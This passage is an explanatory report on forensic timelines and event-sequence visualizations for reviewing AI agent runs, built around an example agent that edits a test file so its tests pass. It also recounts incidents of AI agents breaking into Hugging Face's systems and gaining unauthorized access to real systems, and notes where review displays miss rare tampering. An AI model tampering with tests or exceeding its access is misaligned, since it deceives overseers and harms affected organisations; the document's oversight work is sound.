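4. Correct the clocks. If a clock was fast or slow, the investigator gives the program an offset to add to or subtract from its times.
5. Merge all the entries and sort them by corrected time.
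6. Filter the list by period, source or keyword.
7. Tag the entries that matter and group those that belong to one activity.

Timesketch, an open-source web application, supports the last two steps. Several investigators can search the same timeline, label its entries and comment on them.

### The example run on two clocks

Suppose the reviewer has a trace of the example run, recorded with OpenTelemetry's default settings, which leave out the names of edited files. The reviewer also has a file log from the operating system and a network log from the proxy. The network log shows that the test program downloads a table of tax rates 22 seconds into each test run. The timestamps in the trace and the network log are in sync, but those in the file log are 45 seconds ahead.

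The table shows part of the merged list, sorted by the times in the logs.

| Source | Time in log (s) | Corrected time (s) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 361 | 361 | Agent edits a file |
| Trace | 362 | 362 | Second test run starts |
| Network log | 384 | 384 | Test program downloads tax rates |
| File log | 406 | 361 | billing.py changes |
| Trace | 452 | 452 | Second test run ends |
| Trace | 477 | 477 | Agent edits a file |
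| Trace | 478 | 478 | Third test run starts |
| Network log | 500 | 500 | Test program downloads tax rates |
| File log | 522 | 477 | test_billing.py changes |
| Trace | 568 | 568 | Third test run ends |

Before the correction, test_billing.py seems to change in the middle of the third test run, 22 seconds after the download. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that the test program, not the agent, had fetched new tax rates and updated the expected value.

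The reviewer can spot the mistake because the file log shows no change at the time of either of the agent's edits, but shows one 45 seconds after each. The same gap appears at step 2, when the agent reads billing.py at 20 seconds and the file log records the access at 65. Three equal gaps are unlikely to be a coincidence, so the reviewer subtracts 45 seconds from every time in the file log. The change to test_billing.py then matches the agent's second edit, 23 seconds before the download that seemed to explain it. The new tax rates could still have affected the test result, so the reviewer should also check that the downloads were identical.

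Each read or edit lasts one second in the trace, and the file log could have recorded it at any point in that second, so the matches only narrow the offset to between 44 and 45 seconds. This is precise enough here, but it wouldn't show which of two events half a second apart came first. Clocks also drift, so a long run needs matches near both its beginning and its end. The software that launches the agent could provide them by creating an empty file at both points and recording the time in the trace.

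### Starting from one known event

The main difficulty with a super-timeline is its size. Guðjónsson estimated in 2010 that an ordinary laptop would yield a few hundred thousand file timestamps and perhaps another hundred thousand entries from log2timeline. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that analysts are often overwhelmed unless they have a good starting point, and recommends smaller timelines for a particular question.

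Investigators therefore usually start from one event they know about and read the events before and after it. In one of Guðjónsson's examples, something accessed a suspicious program at 11:33:36. The access time alone doesn't show whether a user started the program or a virus scanner checked it. The browser's history shows that the user had downloaded the program at 11:30:08, and Windows recorded the user starting it at 11:33:39.

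In another of his examples, someone opened a confidential document from a removable drive. Entries from almost three minutes earlier show Windows installing drivers for an iPod, and other records confirm that the iPod was the drive. The example also shows, probably unintentionally, why time zone labels need checking. Guðjónsson's printout labels the installation time as US Eastern but the connection time as UTC. If both labels were right, the drive would have been connected five hours before its drivers were installed. The sequence makes sense only if both times are in the same zone, so one label is presumably wrong.

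A reviewer of an agent run could start from a changed test file or a connection to an unfamiliar server, then use filters to remove some of the unrelated events around it. Sleuth Kit's *Autopsy User Documentation 4.4* describes an option that hides known files, recognized by a digital fingerprint of their contents. This hides much of the operating system, but it could also hide the moment when an agent used a standard program to send data elsewhere.

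Duplicate entries add to the clutter. The edit to test_billing.py could appear four times: in the trace, in the file log, and as the file's modified and changed times. Grouping these entries shortens the list and discourages the reviewer from treating them as four separate confirmations. Three of them rely on the same operating system's clock, so if that clock is wrong, all three times are wrong.

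### Altered and missing records

File times are easy to change. Guðjónsson mentions timestomp, a program written to mislead investigators, and touch, an ordinary Unix command. An agent can also change file times innocently, for example by unpacking an archive that restores the files' old dates. The agent may therefore have created or changed a file even if its timestamps predate the run.

The best protection is a log that the agent cannot write to. Guðjónsson recommends firewall and proxy logs because a suspect usually has no access to them. A proxy log on another machine would show that the billing agent had contacted a server even if the agent had deleted its own transcript. If the connection was encrypted, however, the log might show only the server's name and the amount of data transferred.

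A missing record is harder to interpret when the software includes a language model. Gruber and Hilgert found that when asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks. A reviewer who looked only for scheduled jobs could wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored the request. OpenClaw also doesn't save the exact text the model received, so even a complete timeline of its actions may not explain them.

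### A test with users

Olsson and Boldt (2009) tested whether a merged timeline helps people investigate a computer. Their prototype, CyberForensic TimeLab, plotted all the evidence by time. They compared it with a commercial program, which *Web History Visualisation for Forensic Investigations* identifies as Forensic Toolkit. Guðjónsson reports that participants solved an invented case in 14 minutes with the timeline and 45 minutes with the commercial program. They were also more accurate with the timeline.

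The difference is large, but Olsson and Boldt called the test preliminary. The case was about what someone had done during a particular period, the kind of question a timeline answers best. The two programs also differed in many other ways, so the merged timeline may not account for the whole improvement. The result supports using a timeline when the reviewer knows roughly when something happened, but it is little evidence of whether one helps find an unknown problem in a long record.

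### Published timelines of agent incidents

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reconstructed the attack by giving a log of more than 17,000 events to language-model agents, which assembled a timeline, listed the passwords and keys involved, and separated real damage from decoy activity. This took hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models refused to analyze the log because it contained real attack commands, so the company used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. The disclosure gives no error rate for the timeline.

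A later timeline, summarized in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, counts 3,779 actions on July 9, 1,135 on July 10, 7,677 on July 11, 3,892 on July 12 and 1,130 on July 13. A chart of these figures would draw attention to July 11, which had 44% of the total. But most of the actions failed (Fortune, 2026), so action counts are a poor guide to the damage.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing its models' hacking skills. Neither company knew at first that they were investigating the same incident. According to OpenAI, its staff found Hugging Face credentials on July 20 among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Matches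 like these are stronger evidence than similar timestamps because they don't depend on accurate clocks.

Without such matches, a reviewer may know what happened but not who did it. Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, reports that the research lab Transluce found signs that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website on May 28 and June 9. The tactics resembled those of agents that Transluce had linked to OpenAI, but the lab did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

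An investigation can also fail because investigators didn't collect all the sources. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. SecurityWeek reports that the scan missed a separate batch of transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. It found no further cases of similar severity. A network log from the test computers could have exposed the gap sooner, because the missing runs would have appeared as outside connections with no matching transcript.

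## Comparing two runs or two groups of runs

A reviewer can compare a run with another run of the same task to learn whether a step was unusual, which even a complete and accurate log of one run doesn't show. Gleicher's *Considerations for Visualizing Comparison* divides a comparison into a set of related items and the action a user wants to perform on the relationship between them. For the billing agent, the items could be the example run and a sound run, in which the agent repaired the program and left the test alone. The action would be finding where the two runs diverged.

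### Side by side, merged or animated

A designer can show two runs in three basic ways. A side-by-side display gives each run its own picture. A merged display combines them in one picture and marks what differs, as a diff tool does with two versions of a file. An animation turns one picture into the other, so steps appear, vanish or move.

In *MatrixWave*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues considered side-by-side, animated and merged pictures for comparing visits to a website. They rejected side-by-side pictures for complicated structures because corresponding parts end up far apart, and animation because the user has to keep switching between views. A merged picture avoids both problems, but the software must match corresponding parts beforehand, and the reader may not notice a wrong match.

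*Visualizing Request-Flow Comparison to Aid Performance Diagnosis in Distributed Systems* (Sambasivan, Shafer and colleagues, 2013) directly compared the three layouts with 26 participants, including developers of real distributed systems. The layouts showed results from software described in *Diagnosing performance changes in distributed systems by comparing request flows* (2013). That software takes traces from a period when a system worked well and a period when it didn't, and looks for changes in how requests moved through the system. It then ranks the changes that affected speed to show developers where to start. Each layout had advantages that depended on the type of problem and how people used the display, and none was best throughout.

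Two runs can differ in their steps or only in how long the steps took, so a display's usefulness probably depends on the type of problem. Slides from a 2019 talk at QCon New York, a software conference, contain examples of both kinds of difference. One display marks the spans that two traces share, the spans that only one has, and the places where one has more spans than the other. This display was little help when response times doubled after a company moved some services to a nearby data centre. One trace took 2.74 seconds and the other 4.2, but their structure was almost the same.

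When only one of two runs tampers with a test, the runs usually differ in their steps, so marking the steps that appear in only one run should work well. These marks can be added to the side-by-side view. *The effect of animation, dual view, difference layers, and relative re-layout* (Zaman, Kalra and Stuerzlinger, 2011) found in two user studies of diagram comparison that a plain pair of diagrams was undesirable, but that participants particularly liked a pair with the differences marked on top. The same combination seems a sensible default for agent runs, because a reviewer can read each run's messages in order and still see where the runs diverge.

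### Matching steps by edit distance

Software has to match the steps of two runs before it can mark their differences. ShiViz, the message-diagram tool that Beschastnikh and colleagues built, matches events only if their text is identical. Edit distance is a less strict measure, defined as the lowest total weight of the deletions, insertions and substitutions that turn one sequence of events into another.

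Suppose the sound run starts with the same tool calls as the example run. After the second failed test, however, the agent reads billing.py again and repairs it. Without the model calls and the shared beginning, the sequences are:

- Example run: edit program, tests fail, edit test, tests pass.
- Sound run: edit program, tests fail, read program, edit program, tests pass.

Each deletion, insertion or substitution counts as one edit, and a match counts as zero. Each cell below holds the fewest edits needed to turn the example run up to that row into the sound run up to that column.

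| Example run (down), sound run (across) | Start | Edit program | Fail | Read program | Edit program | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Edit program | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fail | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Edit test | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Pass | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The software fills each cell with the smallest of three numbers:

- the cell above plus 1, which means deleting the row's event;
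- the cell to the left plus 1, which means inserting the column's event;
- the cell diagonally above and to the left, plus 0 if the two events match or 1 if they don't.

Where "edit test" meets "read program", these numbers are 2, 2 and 1, so the cell holds 1. The bottom-right cell gives the distance between the runs, which is 2.

The software finds which steps correspond by working back from that cell to the start, following the choices that produced each minimum. Here two routes give the same minimum total. One pairs the edit to the test with the sound run's second reading of the program, and the other pairs it with the second repair. Which pair the reviewer sees may depend only on the order in which the software tries the options.

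Changing the price of a substitution changes the result:

| Cost of a substitution | Distance | Partner of the edit to the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for any two events | 2 | Either the read or the second repair |
| 0.5 for two edits, 1 for other events | 1.5 | The second repair |
| 3 for any two events | 3 | None |

With the last setting, deleting one event and inserting another costs 2, so the software never substitutes. A merged display would then look like this, with a minus sign for steps only in the example run and a plus sign for steps only in the sound run:

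```
  Edit billing.py
  Tests fail
- Edit test_billing.py
+ Read billing.py
+ Edit billing.py
  Tests pass
```

The setting in the middle row is better for explaining the difference, because it aligns the tampering with the repair that the agent should have made. The high cost is safer for finding the tampering, because an unmatched step is hard to overlook. Giving all edits the same event type is the worst choice. The edit to the test then matches the second repair at zero cost, the distance falls to 1, and the display marks only the sound run's harmless read.

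The distance is a poor indicator of wrongdoing. Another sound run in which the agent read five extra files would be at a distance of 5 from the first run, more than twice as far as the run with the tampering.

Edit distance also treats a run as a list, so it ignores which span caused which. *Enabling Multi-Dimensional Distributed Trace Comparison with Contrast* (2026) describes methods that compare traces as graphs instead. Jaeger draws the difference between two traces' graphs, and a method by Mace and Fonseca calculates how similar their structures are. AgentTrails merges similar tool calls from several runs into one node. Whatever the method, two traces provide little statistical context, and a difference between them may be ordinary variation.

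### Why two sound runs differ

Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so an agent can respond differently to the same prompt. Each response becomes part of the next prompt, so a small difference early on can lead the agent to use a different file, tool or plan. The agent's environment can also change, for example when a search returns new results.

These differences accumulate quickly. Suppose two runs have a 90% chance of making the same choice at each decision, independently of the others. They then have a 35% chance of agreeing on ten decisions in a row, and about a 1 in 38,000 chance of agreeing on a hundred. Two long, sound runs are therefore likely to differ at many steps, and a display that marks every difference will mark most of both runs.

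A difference between runs matters mainly for its consequences. The reviewer should open the step if one agent deletes a file, contacts another server or changes what a test expects, but can usually skip differences in how a plan is worded or the order in which two files are read. File reads usually matter less, unless a file contains instructions that the agent then follows.

The most useful point to compare is where two agents faced much the same situation and acted differently. In the billing runs, this is just after the second failed test. The reviewer can check what happened at that point in other runs. If the agent repaired the program in 19 of 20 runs and edited the test in one, the edit is not normal variation. If it edited the test in all 20, the reviewer would need another standard to judge the edit, such as the user's instruction or a prescribed process.

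### Comparing milestones instead of steps

If runs differ at most of their steps, a display can compare what they achieved at each stage. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *InconLens*, developed such a display for repeated runs of a multi-agent system in which one agent, the orchestrator, directs the others. Its basic unit is the "information node", a milestone such as "found the exchange rate", however the agents reached it. The tool builds these nodes in four steps:

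1. It keeps the orchestrator's messages and sets aside the other agents' detailed work.
2. It converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Where two neighbouring messages differ by more than a set amount, it starts a new segment.
3. A language model summarizes each segment, and the tool merges similar summaries into candidate nodes.
4. A developer renames, merges, splits, adds or removes candidates. Only the nodes that the developer confirms go into the analysis.

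A language model then judges which nodes each run completed. InconLens draws the result as a flow from left to right, with thicker links where more runs took the same path. Green links mark success, red links failure, and orange links an initial failure that the agents recovered from. Clicking on a link shows the actions behind it, with one row per run, and the user can open the original log from there.

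In a case study, one developer examined five runs in which Magentic-One, a multi-agent system from Microsoft, tried and failed to rebalance an investment portfolio. The nodes included reading two local files, finding three share prices and an exchange rate, and writing a program to calculate the trades. The developer saw that the runs had failed at different nodes. In some, the web-browsing agent kept returning to the same sites until it was blocked by reCAPTCHA, a test for keeping out automated programs. More successful runs had switched to writing a script that fetched the data.

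The case shows how milestones can help a developer find a cause buried in the log. It also shows why success is a poor measure of good conduct. The display shows the script as progress because it got the agents past an obstacle, but a reviewer would still have to check whether the sites allowed automated collection.

Yan and colleagues also asked five people with experience of agent systems to work through the same case in sessions of about 70 minutes. The participants praised the flow diagram and the path from overview to detail, and one said the tool replaced hours of comparing logs line by line. They rated the mental demand at 2.8 on a seven-point scale. The study had no comparison group and did not measure how often participants diagnosed a failure correctly, so it does not show whether the tool made them more accurate.

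Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may misjudge whether a run completed a node, and that nodes are hard to define when runs take very different paths. Coarse nodes omit important details, and fine ones may apply to only one run. For the billing agent, a node called "tests pass" would be green in both the sound run and the example run. The tool also prioritises milestones that recur across runs, so it is unlikely to suggest one for rare tampering. A reviewer who already suspects tampering could add a node called "repaired the program without changing the test".

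### Two groups in one picture

A reviewer with hundreds of runs from an old agent and hundreds from a new one needs to compare the groups rather than individual runs. MatrixWave compares two groups of website visits, either from different days or by different kinds of visitor. Such data is usually shown in a Sankey diagram, which has a column for each step and ribbons whose width shows how many people went from one page to the next. With many pages, the ribbons cross too often for readers to follow them.

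MatrixWave, by Zhao and colleagues, replaces the ribbons between each pair of steps with a transition matrix, which has a row for each page people could come from and a column for each page they could go to. The size of a black square in each cell shows the average number of people in the two groups who made that move. The cell's background color shows the difference between the groups, with orange for one direction and purple for the other. MatrixWave turns the matrices 45 degrees and joins them in a zigzag, so that the pages at one step are both the columns of one matrix and the rows of the next.

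They compared this design with a Sankey diagram that used the same colours and controls. Twelve volunteers at a technology company answered eight multiple-choice questions using each design. The data covered the first six steps of the 1,000 most common visits on two days.

| Result | MatrixWave | Sankey diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 95% | 79% |
| Average time per correct answer | 34.0 s | 38.2 s |
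| Participants who preferred it (two were neutral) | 8 | 2 |

MatrixWave's advantage in accuracy was largest, at about 30%, on questions about links between pages. It was significantly faster only on questions about total traffic between two steps. Some participants found the zigzag hard to understand at first, and the tilted labels were uncomfortable to read. The researchers highlighted the relevant pages before each question, so the experiment tested how well people could read a difference but not whether they could find it.

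MatrixWave needs changes before it can compare agent runs. It matches events by name and step number, so one extra read early in a run moves every later event to another column. Aligning the runs on a sentinel event, such as the first failed test, would reduce this shift. Keeping only the most common sequences would be a mistake, because it could remove the few runs with tampering.

The meaning of the colours changes too. Suppose 4 of 200 runs of the old agent and 14 of 200 runs of the new one go straight from a failed test to editing the test. The cell would contain a tiny square on a strongly coloured background, because the average is only 9 runs but the increase is 250%. A reviewer of agents should look at that square first. For a website, it is reasonable to consider moderate changes on busy pages more important than large changes on quiet ones, as one participant in the MatrixWave study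 did.

### Hundreds of differences at once

It takes a statistical test to judge whether a rise from 4 runs to 14 reflects a real change in the agent. CoCo, a tool from the Human-Computer Interaction Lab (HCIL) at the University of Maryland, compares two groups of event sequences, or cohorts, on many measures and combines the statistical results with visual displays. Malik's dissertation, *A Visual Analytics Approach to Comparing Cohorts of Event Sequences*, calls this "high-volume hypothesis testing" and reports one user study and ten case studies, four in medicine and the others in fields such as education, sport and security. HCIL's *CoCo* page also lists a publication on a later application to large web logs.

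A statistical test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ. For 4 of 200 runs in one group and 14 of 200 in the other, a standard test of two proportions gives 0.016. Researchers commonly call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05, so this difference would count as significant.

A reviewer comparing two groups of runs may test many differences at once. If the log has 20 event types, there are 400 possible transitions from one type to the next. If each is tested at the 5 percent level, about 20 will appear significant by chance even if the two agents behave identically. A display that colours only the significant differences would then show about 20 differences that look real, and the reviewer could probably think of an explanation for each.

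The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 400 tests, the p-value must be below 0.000125. If 4 runs of the old agent contain the transition, at least 24 runs of the new agent must contain it for the difference to be significant, compared with 12 for a single test. The rise to 14 is therefore no longer significant, although it may still be real. A less strict approach limits the expected share of false results among the differences reported.

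Another solution is to look for differences in one half of the runs, then test only those differences on the other half. Of 20 chance findings, about one should pass the second test. A reviewer who was worried about edits to tests from the start can also test that comparison on its own, as long as they named it before looking at the data and didn't pick it because it stood out in the display.

None of these methods corrects an unfair comparison. If the new agent received harder tasks, it would encounter more failed tests and have more chances to tamper with them. Both agents should therefore run several times on each of the same tasks, and the analysis should account for which runs share a task.

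Statistical significance matters only for claims about the groups, such as the claim that the new agent tampers more often than the old one. If a single run contains an edit that the user had forbidden, the reviewer should open that run, however common such edits are in either group.

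## Summarizing thousands of event sequences in one picture

A reviewer who has a thousand runs and isn't looking for a specific problem first needs to know what the agents usually did. Stacking the runs in rows, as LifeLines2 does with patient records, soon takes too much space; one LifeLines2 screen had room for only 8 of 377 records. Summary displays save space by merging sequences that have something in common, so the size of the picture depends mostly on the number of different patterns. Reviewers need to know what information each way of merging discards.

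### Merging sequences that begin alike

LifeFlow grew out of a question from Phuong Ho, an emergency physician. He wanted to monitor "bounce backs", patients who leave intensive care for an ordinary ward and have to return within 48 hours. LifeLines2 could find patients with a pattern he already knew, but it couldn't show him which patterns were common or unexpected. Wongsuphasawat, Guerra Gómez and colleagues (2011), in *LifeFlow*, therefore proposed an overview of all the sequences at once. Wongsuphasawat (2012), in *Interactive Exploration of Temporal Event Sequences*, explains how the software builds it:

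1. All the sequences start in one group.
2. The software splits the group by the type of the first event, then splits each new group by the type of the next event, and so on until the sequences end. The result is a prefix tree, in which two sequences share a path until their first difference.
3. Each node of the tree stores the number of sequences that reach it. Each link stores the average time between its two events.
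4. The software draws each node as a vertical bar, coloured by event type. The bar's height is proportional to the number of sequences, and its distance from the previous bar is proportional to the mean time between them. Where a path splits, the tallest branch goes on top.

If the user aligns the sequences on a sentinel event, the software builds one tree forwards from that event and another backwards.

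Suppose a team has 1,000 runs of the billing agent. If we leave out the model calls, the runs form the tree below, where each further indent is the next step. The last column gives the height of each bar on an 800-pixel-high display.

```
                              Runs    Height (pixels)
Read program                 1,000    800
  Tests fail                 1,000    800
    Edit program               980    784
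      Tests pass               900    720
      Tests fail                80     64
        Edit program            60     48
          Tests pass            60     48
        Edit test               20     16
          Tests pass            20     16
    Read specification          19     15.2
      Edit program              19     15.2
        Tests pass              19     15.2
    Delete database              1      0.8
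```

The picture replaces 4,178 events with thirteen bars. It shows that most agents repaired the program on the first attempt, and that a quarter of those whose first repair failed then edited the test.

LifeFlow's tree keeps the order of events but replaces their individual times with an average. In a sample of hospital records, most patients who went home from the emergency room did so within six hours, and most of the others left after exactly twelve. The mean hides the second group, although LifeFlow shows the full distribution when the user points at the gap. An average can also mislead a reviewer about a single agent run. If 999 agents take two seconds between two steps and one takes an hour, the mean is 5.6 seconds, which matches none of the runs. LifeFlow also offers the median, but here it would be two seconds, which hides the delay completely.

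Once two sequences differ, their branches never rejoin, even if the remaining events are the same, so the tree grows quickly when sequences are long. A reader of the tree above also has to add up four bars to count the runs that ended with a passing test. Wongsuphasawat recommends LifeFlow for data with fewer than 100 patterns and fewer than 40 events per record. The number of records matters much less, and his version could handle up to 250,000. Agent runs often have more than 40 steps, and one extra file read near the beginning starts a new branch.

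### Searching for what is absent

EventFlow extends LifeFlow to interval events. In the merged picture, it draws a thin bar at the start and end of each interval and fills the space between them with a paler shade. Where two intervals overlap, it mixes their colours, so red and blue make purple. Monroe and colleagues consider this readable for up to three interval types at a time.

EventFlow can also search for events that did not happen. A point event is absent when it does not occur during a whole stretch of time, as when a patient has chest pains and then no heart attack for the rest of the record. An interval event can be absent in two ways. A patient may never take a certain drug after a heart attack, which Monroe and colleagues call a "span absence", or may stop taking it at some point, which they call a "point absence".

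These searches would be useful for reviewing agents, because some misconduct consists of a missing step, and the merged picture has no bar for a step that didn't happen. A reviewer could look for runs in which an agent edited a test before the user had approved anything. If the user gave permission for a limited period, the reviewer could record that period as an interval and search for edits outside it.

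### From 2,724 elements to 492

EventFlow's designers soon found that real data could make the merged picture unreadable. Researchers at the US Army's Pharmacovigilance Center wanted to know whether doctors were prescribing long-acting beta agonists (LABAs), a type of asthma drug, only after trying milder ones. They loaded the records of 100 patients, hardly any two of whom had the same sequence of prescriptions. Monroe, Lan and colleagues report in *Temporal Event Sequence Simplification* that the first picture contained over 2,700 coloured bars and looked like "confetti".

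The researchers simplified the data in eight steps:

| Operation | Bars left |
|---|---|
| Mark each patient's new LABA prescription | 2,724 |
| Remove irrelevant event types | 2,694 |
| Replace a LABA and a steroid taken together with one combined interval | 2,061 |
| Replace the marked prescription with a "New LABA" interval | 1,993 |
| Merge prescriptions of the same drug that are within 14 days of each other | 1,450 |
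| Combine three similar low-dose drugs into one type | 1,332 |
| Align all records on the new LABA prescription | 1,123 |
| Keep only the six months before and after it | 491 |

Monroe and colleagues count 492 bars in the final picture. The researchers saw at once that many patients had received no other treatment in the six months before the LABA, contrary to recommended practice.

Only two of the steps, removing event types and applying the six-month limit, simply delete events, and together they account for 662 of the 2,233 bars that disappeared. The researchers removed another 701 by replacing combinations of events with single intervals, using a search-and-replace function like a word processor's. Merging nearby prescriptions and combining similar drugs removed 661 more, and aligning the records removed the remaining 209. Even so, an average bar in the final picture represents only about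 two patients.

Replacing and merging events depends on medical judgement. Merging prescriptions within 14 days of each other assumes that a patient who refills a prescription a few days late has kept taking the drug. In a second study, of 1,000 opioid patients, the researchers replaced prescriptions with "acute", "intermediate" and "chronic" episodes, which reduced the picture from 1,064 bars to 180. They defined an acute episode as one that lasted under 60 days and had at most two prescriptions, and a different definition would have changed the picture.

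A reviewer of agent runs could likewise replace every cycle of editing and testing with one interval called "debugging". This would make the picture much simpler, but it would hide the edits to tests. Monroe and colleagues warn that simplifying is riskier for people who are still looking for a question than for those who already have one. A reviewer looking for unknown problems doesn't yet know which events matter, so they may remove the evidence before seeing it.

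### Merging by what has happened so far

Outflow lets paths join again after they have split. Wongsuphasawat and Gotz designed it for the records of 6,328 patients at risk of heart failure, each a dated list of symptoms (*Exploring Flow, Factors, and Outcomes of Temporal Event Sequences*, 2012). Each node is the set of symptoms a patient has had so far, so patients who develop ankle swelling and then a cough reach the same node as those who develop the cough first.

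Outflow's picture runs from left to right, with one layer of nodes for each number of events. A node's height shows how many patients reached it. Each link includes a rectangle whose width shows the average time until the next event and whose colour shows the patients' average outcome, from red for the worst through yellow to green for the best. In Outflow's picture of Manchester United's 2010–11 football season, the nodes are scores and the colours show how often the team went on to win.

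Merging by sets saves a lot of space. Five symptoms that can each appear once form 32 possible sets but 326 possible sequences, counting the empty set and the empty sequence. Merging this way discards the order of events, on the assumption that order doesn't matter and that an event stays in force once it has happened. The heart-failure data also included only the first occurrence of each symptom.

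Both assumptions are doubtful for agent runs. One agent might write a stricter test and then change the program, while another changes the program, fails, and then weakens the test. Both would reach the same node if their other events were the same. If the software kept only first occurrences, an agent that tried one repair would also look the same as one that tried thirty. An agent can also undo an event, for example by restoring a file it deleted.

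The colours could mislead a reviewer too. If the outcome is whether the tests pass, a path where the agent edited a test to make it pass is as green as one where it fixed the code. A better outcome measure would help only on paths that few good runs share. On a path shared by 1,000 runs, one bad run lowers the average from 1 to 0.999, and the change in colour would be too small to see.

### Too many types of event

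Gotz and Stavropoulos (2014) argue in *DecisionFlow* that these displays work only for a small number of event types. LifeFlow identifies types by colour, and its designers demonstrated it with six. Outflow doesn't need a colour for each type, but Gotz and Stavropoulos judge that its paths become tangled with more than about 20 types. That limit doesn't come from an experiment, but it is plausible because 20 events that can each happen once form over a million possible sets.

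Medical records can have thousands of event types, and agent logs can too if each file or command counts as its own type. Combining types reduces their number but can hide an edit to a test among other edits. Mauriello, Shneiderman and colleagues watched analysts use EventFlow and identified three techniques for reducing the number of event categories in a first overview (*Simplifying Overviews of Temporal Event Sequences*, 2016).

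Gotz and Stavropoulos object that EventFlow draws everything first and simplifies afterwards, which fails if the first picture is unreadable. Their tool, DecisionFlow, starts with a few milestones the user chooses, such as a diagnosis and an operation. It calculates statistics on the events between them, and the user can then add more events to the picture. In their study, 12 people completed analysis tasks quickly and accurately on data with more than 3,500 event types. A reviewer of agent runs could use the first failed test and the final report as milestones.

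### Letting software choose the patterns

Other researchers have automated the simplification with software that searches for patterns and draws only those, leaving out most of the events. *A Comparative Evaluation of Visual Summarization Techniques for Event Sequences* (Zinat, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes three such methods.

CoreFlow ranks the events, for example by how many sequences contain them, and adds the top one to the summary. It separates the sequences that contain this event from those that don't. It then removes everything up to and including the event from the sequences that contain it, and repeats the process on both groups. It stops when the number of sequences left falls below a limit called the minimum support.

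On the 1,000 billing runs, with a minimum support of 5% and ties going to the earlier event, CoreFlow would first choose "read program" and then "tests fail", which are in all the runs. Next comes "edit program", which is in 999. All 999 later reach "tests pass", so CoreFlow chooses that and drops any events between the two. The summary is a single line, "read program, tests fail, edit program, tests pass", with the number 999 beside it. The line is true of all 999 runs, but it leaves out the test edits that 20 of them made on the way. It also leaves out the second failed test, even though that happened in 8% of runs, which is above the 5% minimum.

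SentenTree, originally a tool for summarizing tweets, also searches for frequent patterns in the part that CoreFlow cuts off. It draws them as a graph in which paths can split and join. In this example it should find the second failed test and the second repair, but not the edits to the test, which occur in only 2% of runs.

Sequence Synopsis clusters similar sequences and summarizes each cluster with one typical pattern. It uses minimum description length, which favours the shortest complete description of the data. Here the description consists of the patterns plus the corrections needed to recover the original sequences from them. A pattern is therefore included if it removes enough corrections to make the whole description shorter. Twenty similar runs might justify a pattern of their own, but a single run can probably be described more briefly with corrections, which do not appear in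 the picture.

### Testing three summaries on 180 people

Zinat and colleagues compared the three methods in an online experiment with 180 participants. They used six datasets: treatment of injured children, movements of emergency patients, a basketball match, car journeys through a nature reserve, work on software bugs, and professors' careers. Each had between 40 and 1,000 sequences. Two were for detecting anomalies, two for identifying common patterns, and two for finding clusters.

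Each participant worked with one dataset at one of six levels of detail. They rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each method's summary matched a statement about the data, for example, that 37 of 100 emergency patients went home alive. With three statements per method, this produced 1,620 ratings. The researchers drew all the summaries in the same plain style so that graphic design would not affect the result.

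| Result | CoreFlow | SentenTree | Sequence Synopsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating out of 7 | 2.95 | 3.35 | 3.86 |
| Typical time per summary | 31 s | 34 s | 46 s |
| Share of the complaints about missing key events | 46.5% | 38.2% | 15.2% |

The times are approximate because Zinat and colleagues report only logarithms, which are read here as natural logarithms of seconds. The differences in ratings and times were statistically significant, but the type of task had no significant effect on either. Sequence Synopsis also took about an hour to run on the car journeys, while the other methods took less than a minute on every dataset.

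Even the best method scored below the middle of the scale, so participants often did not find the stated fact in the picture. Their task was also easier than a reviewer's, because the researchers told them what to look for. The anomalies were not especially rare either. In one, about half of 215 injured children had not received their checks in the right order, and in another, 8 of 40 people had no publications or conferences after becoming professors. The experiment is good evidence that Sequence Synopsis loses fewer important events than the other two methods, but not that any of the three can reveal one bad run in a thousand.

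### Keeping the individual events

Sequen-C, a recent system, restores some of the detail that averages remove. It groups similar sequences into clusters and lets the user move from a few large clusters down to single sequences. *EventBox* (Montana, Magallanes and colleagues, 2025) added a new way to draw a group of events in Sequen-C. An EventBox is a rectangle in which each event is a dot. By default, the dot's horizontal position shows how long the event lasted and its vertical position shows when it started. Lines mark the quartiles of the durations, and grey shading marks the areas with outliers, which are durations more than 1.5 times the interquartile range below the first quartile or above the third.

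In a study of 25,243 emergency calls, an EventBox showed that one call had lasted more than five hours, including the wait for an ambulance. The analyst looked into the longest calls and found that most were requests to move patients between a healthcare facility and an emergency department. The analyst could not have found the long calls, or the reason for them, from an average.

Eighteen newcomers answered 15 multiple-choice questions with the system and got 90% right on average, taking about a minute and a half per question. The researchers running the sessions helped participants without giving away answers. Only 8 of the 18 got one question right, because every answer looked plausible to a person who had skipped a step. Montana and colleagues did not compare the system with another tool, so the result shows that people can learn to use it, but not that it is better than a simpler one.

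For agent runs, an EventBox would show a tool call that took unusually long, but not the one-second edit to the test in the example run. The outlier rule works only if the misconduct is unusual in the attribute the reviewer chose to plot.

### The run that gets less than one pixel

In the tree of 1,000 billing runs, the run that deleted a database is a bar 0.8 pixels high. The software has to round the bar to one pixel, blend it with its neighbour or leave it out. The bar is also at the bottom, because LifeFlow puts the tallest branches on top. To make it ten pixels high, the reviewer would have to enlarge the whole picture until it was twelve and a half screens high. With 100,000 runs, each run's bar would be 0.008 pixels high.

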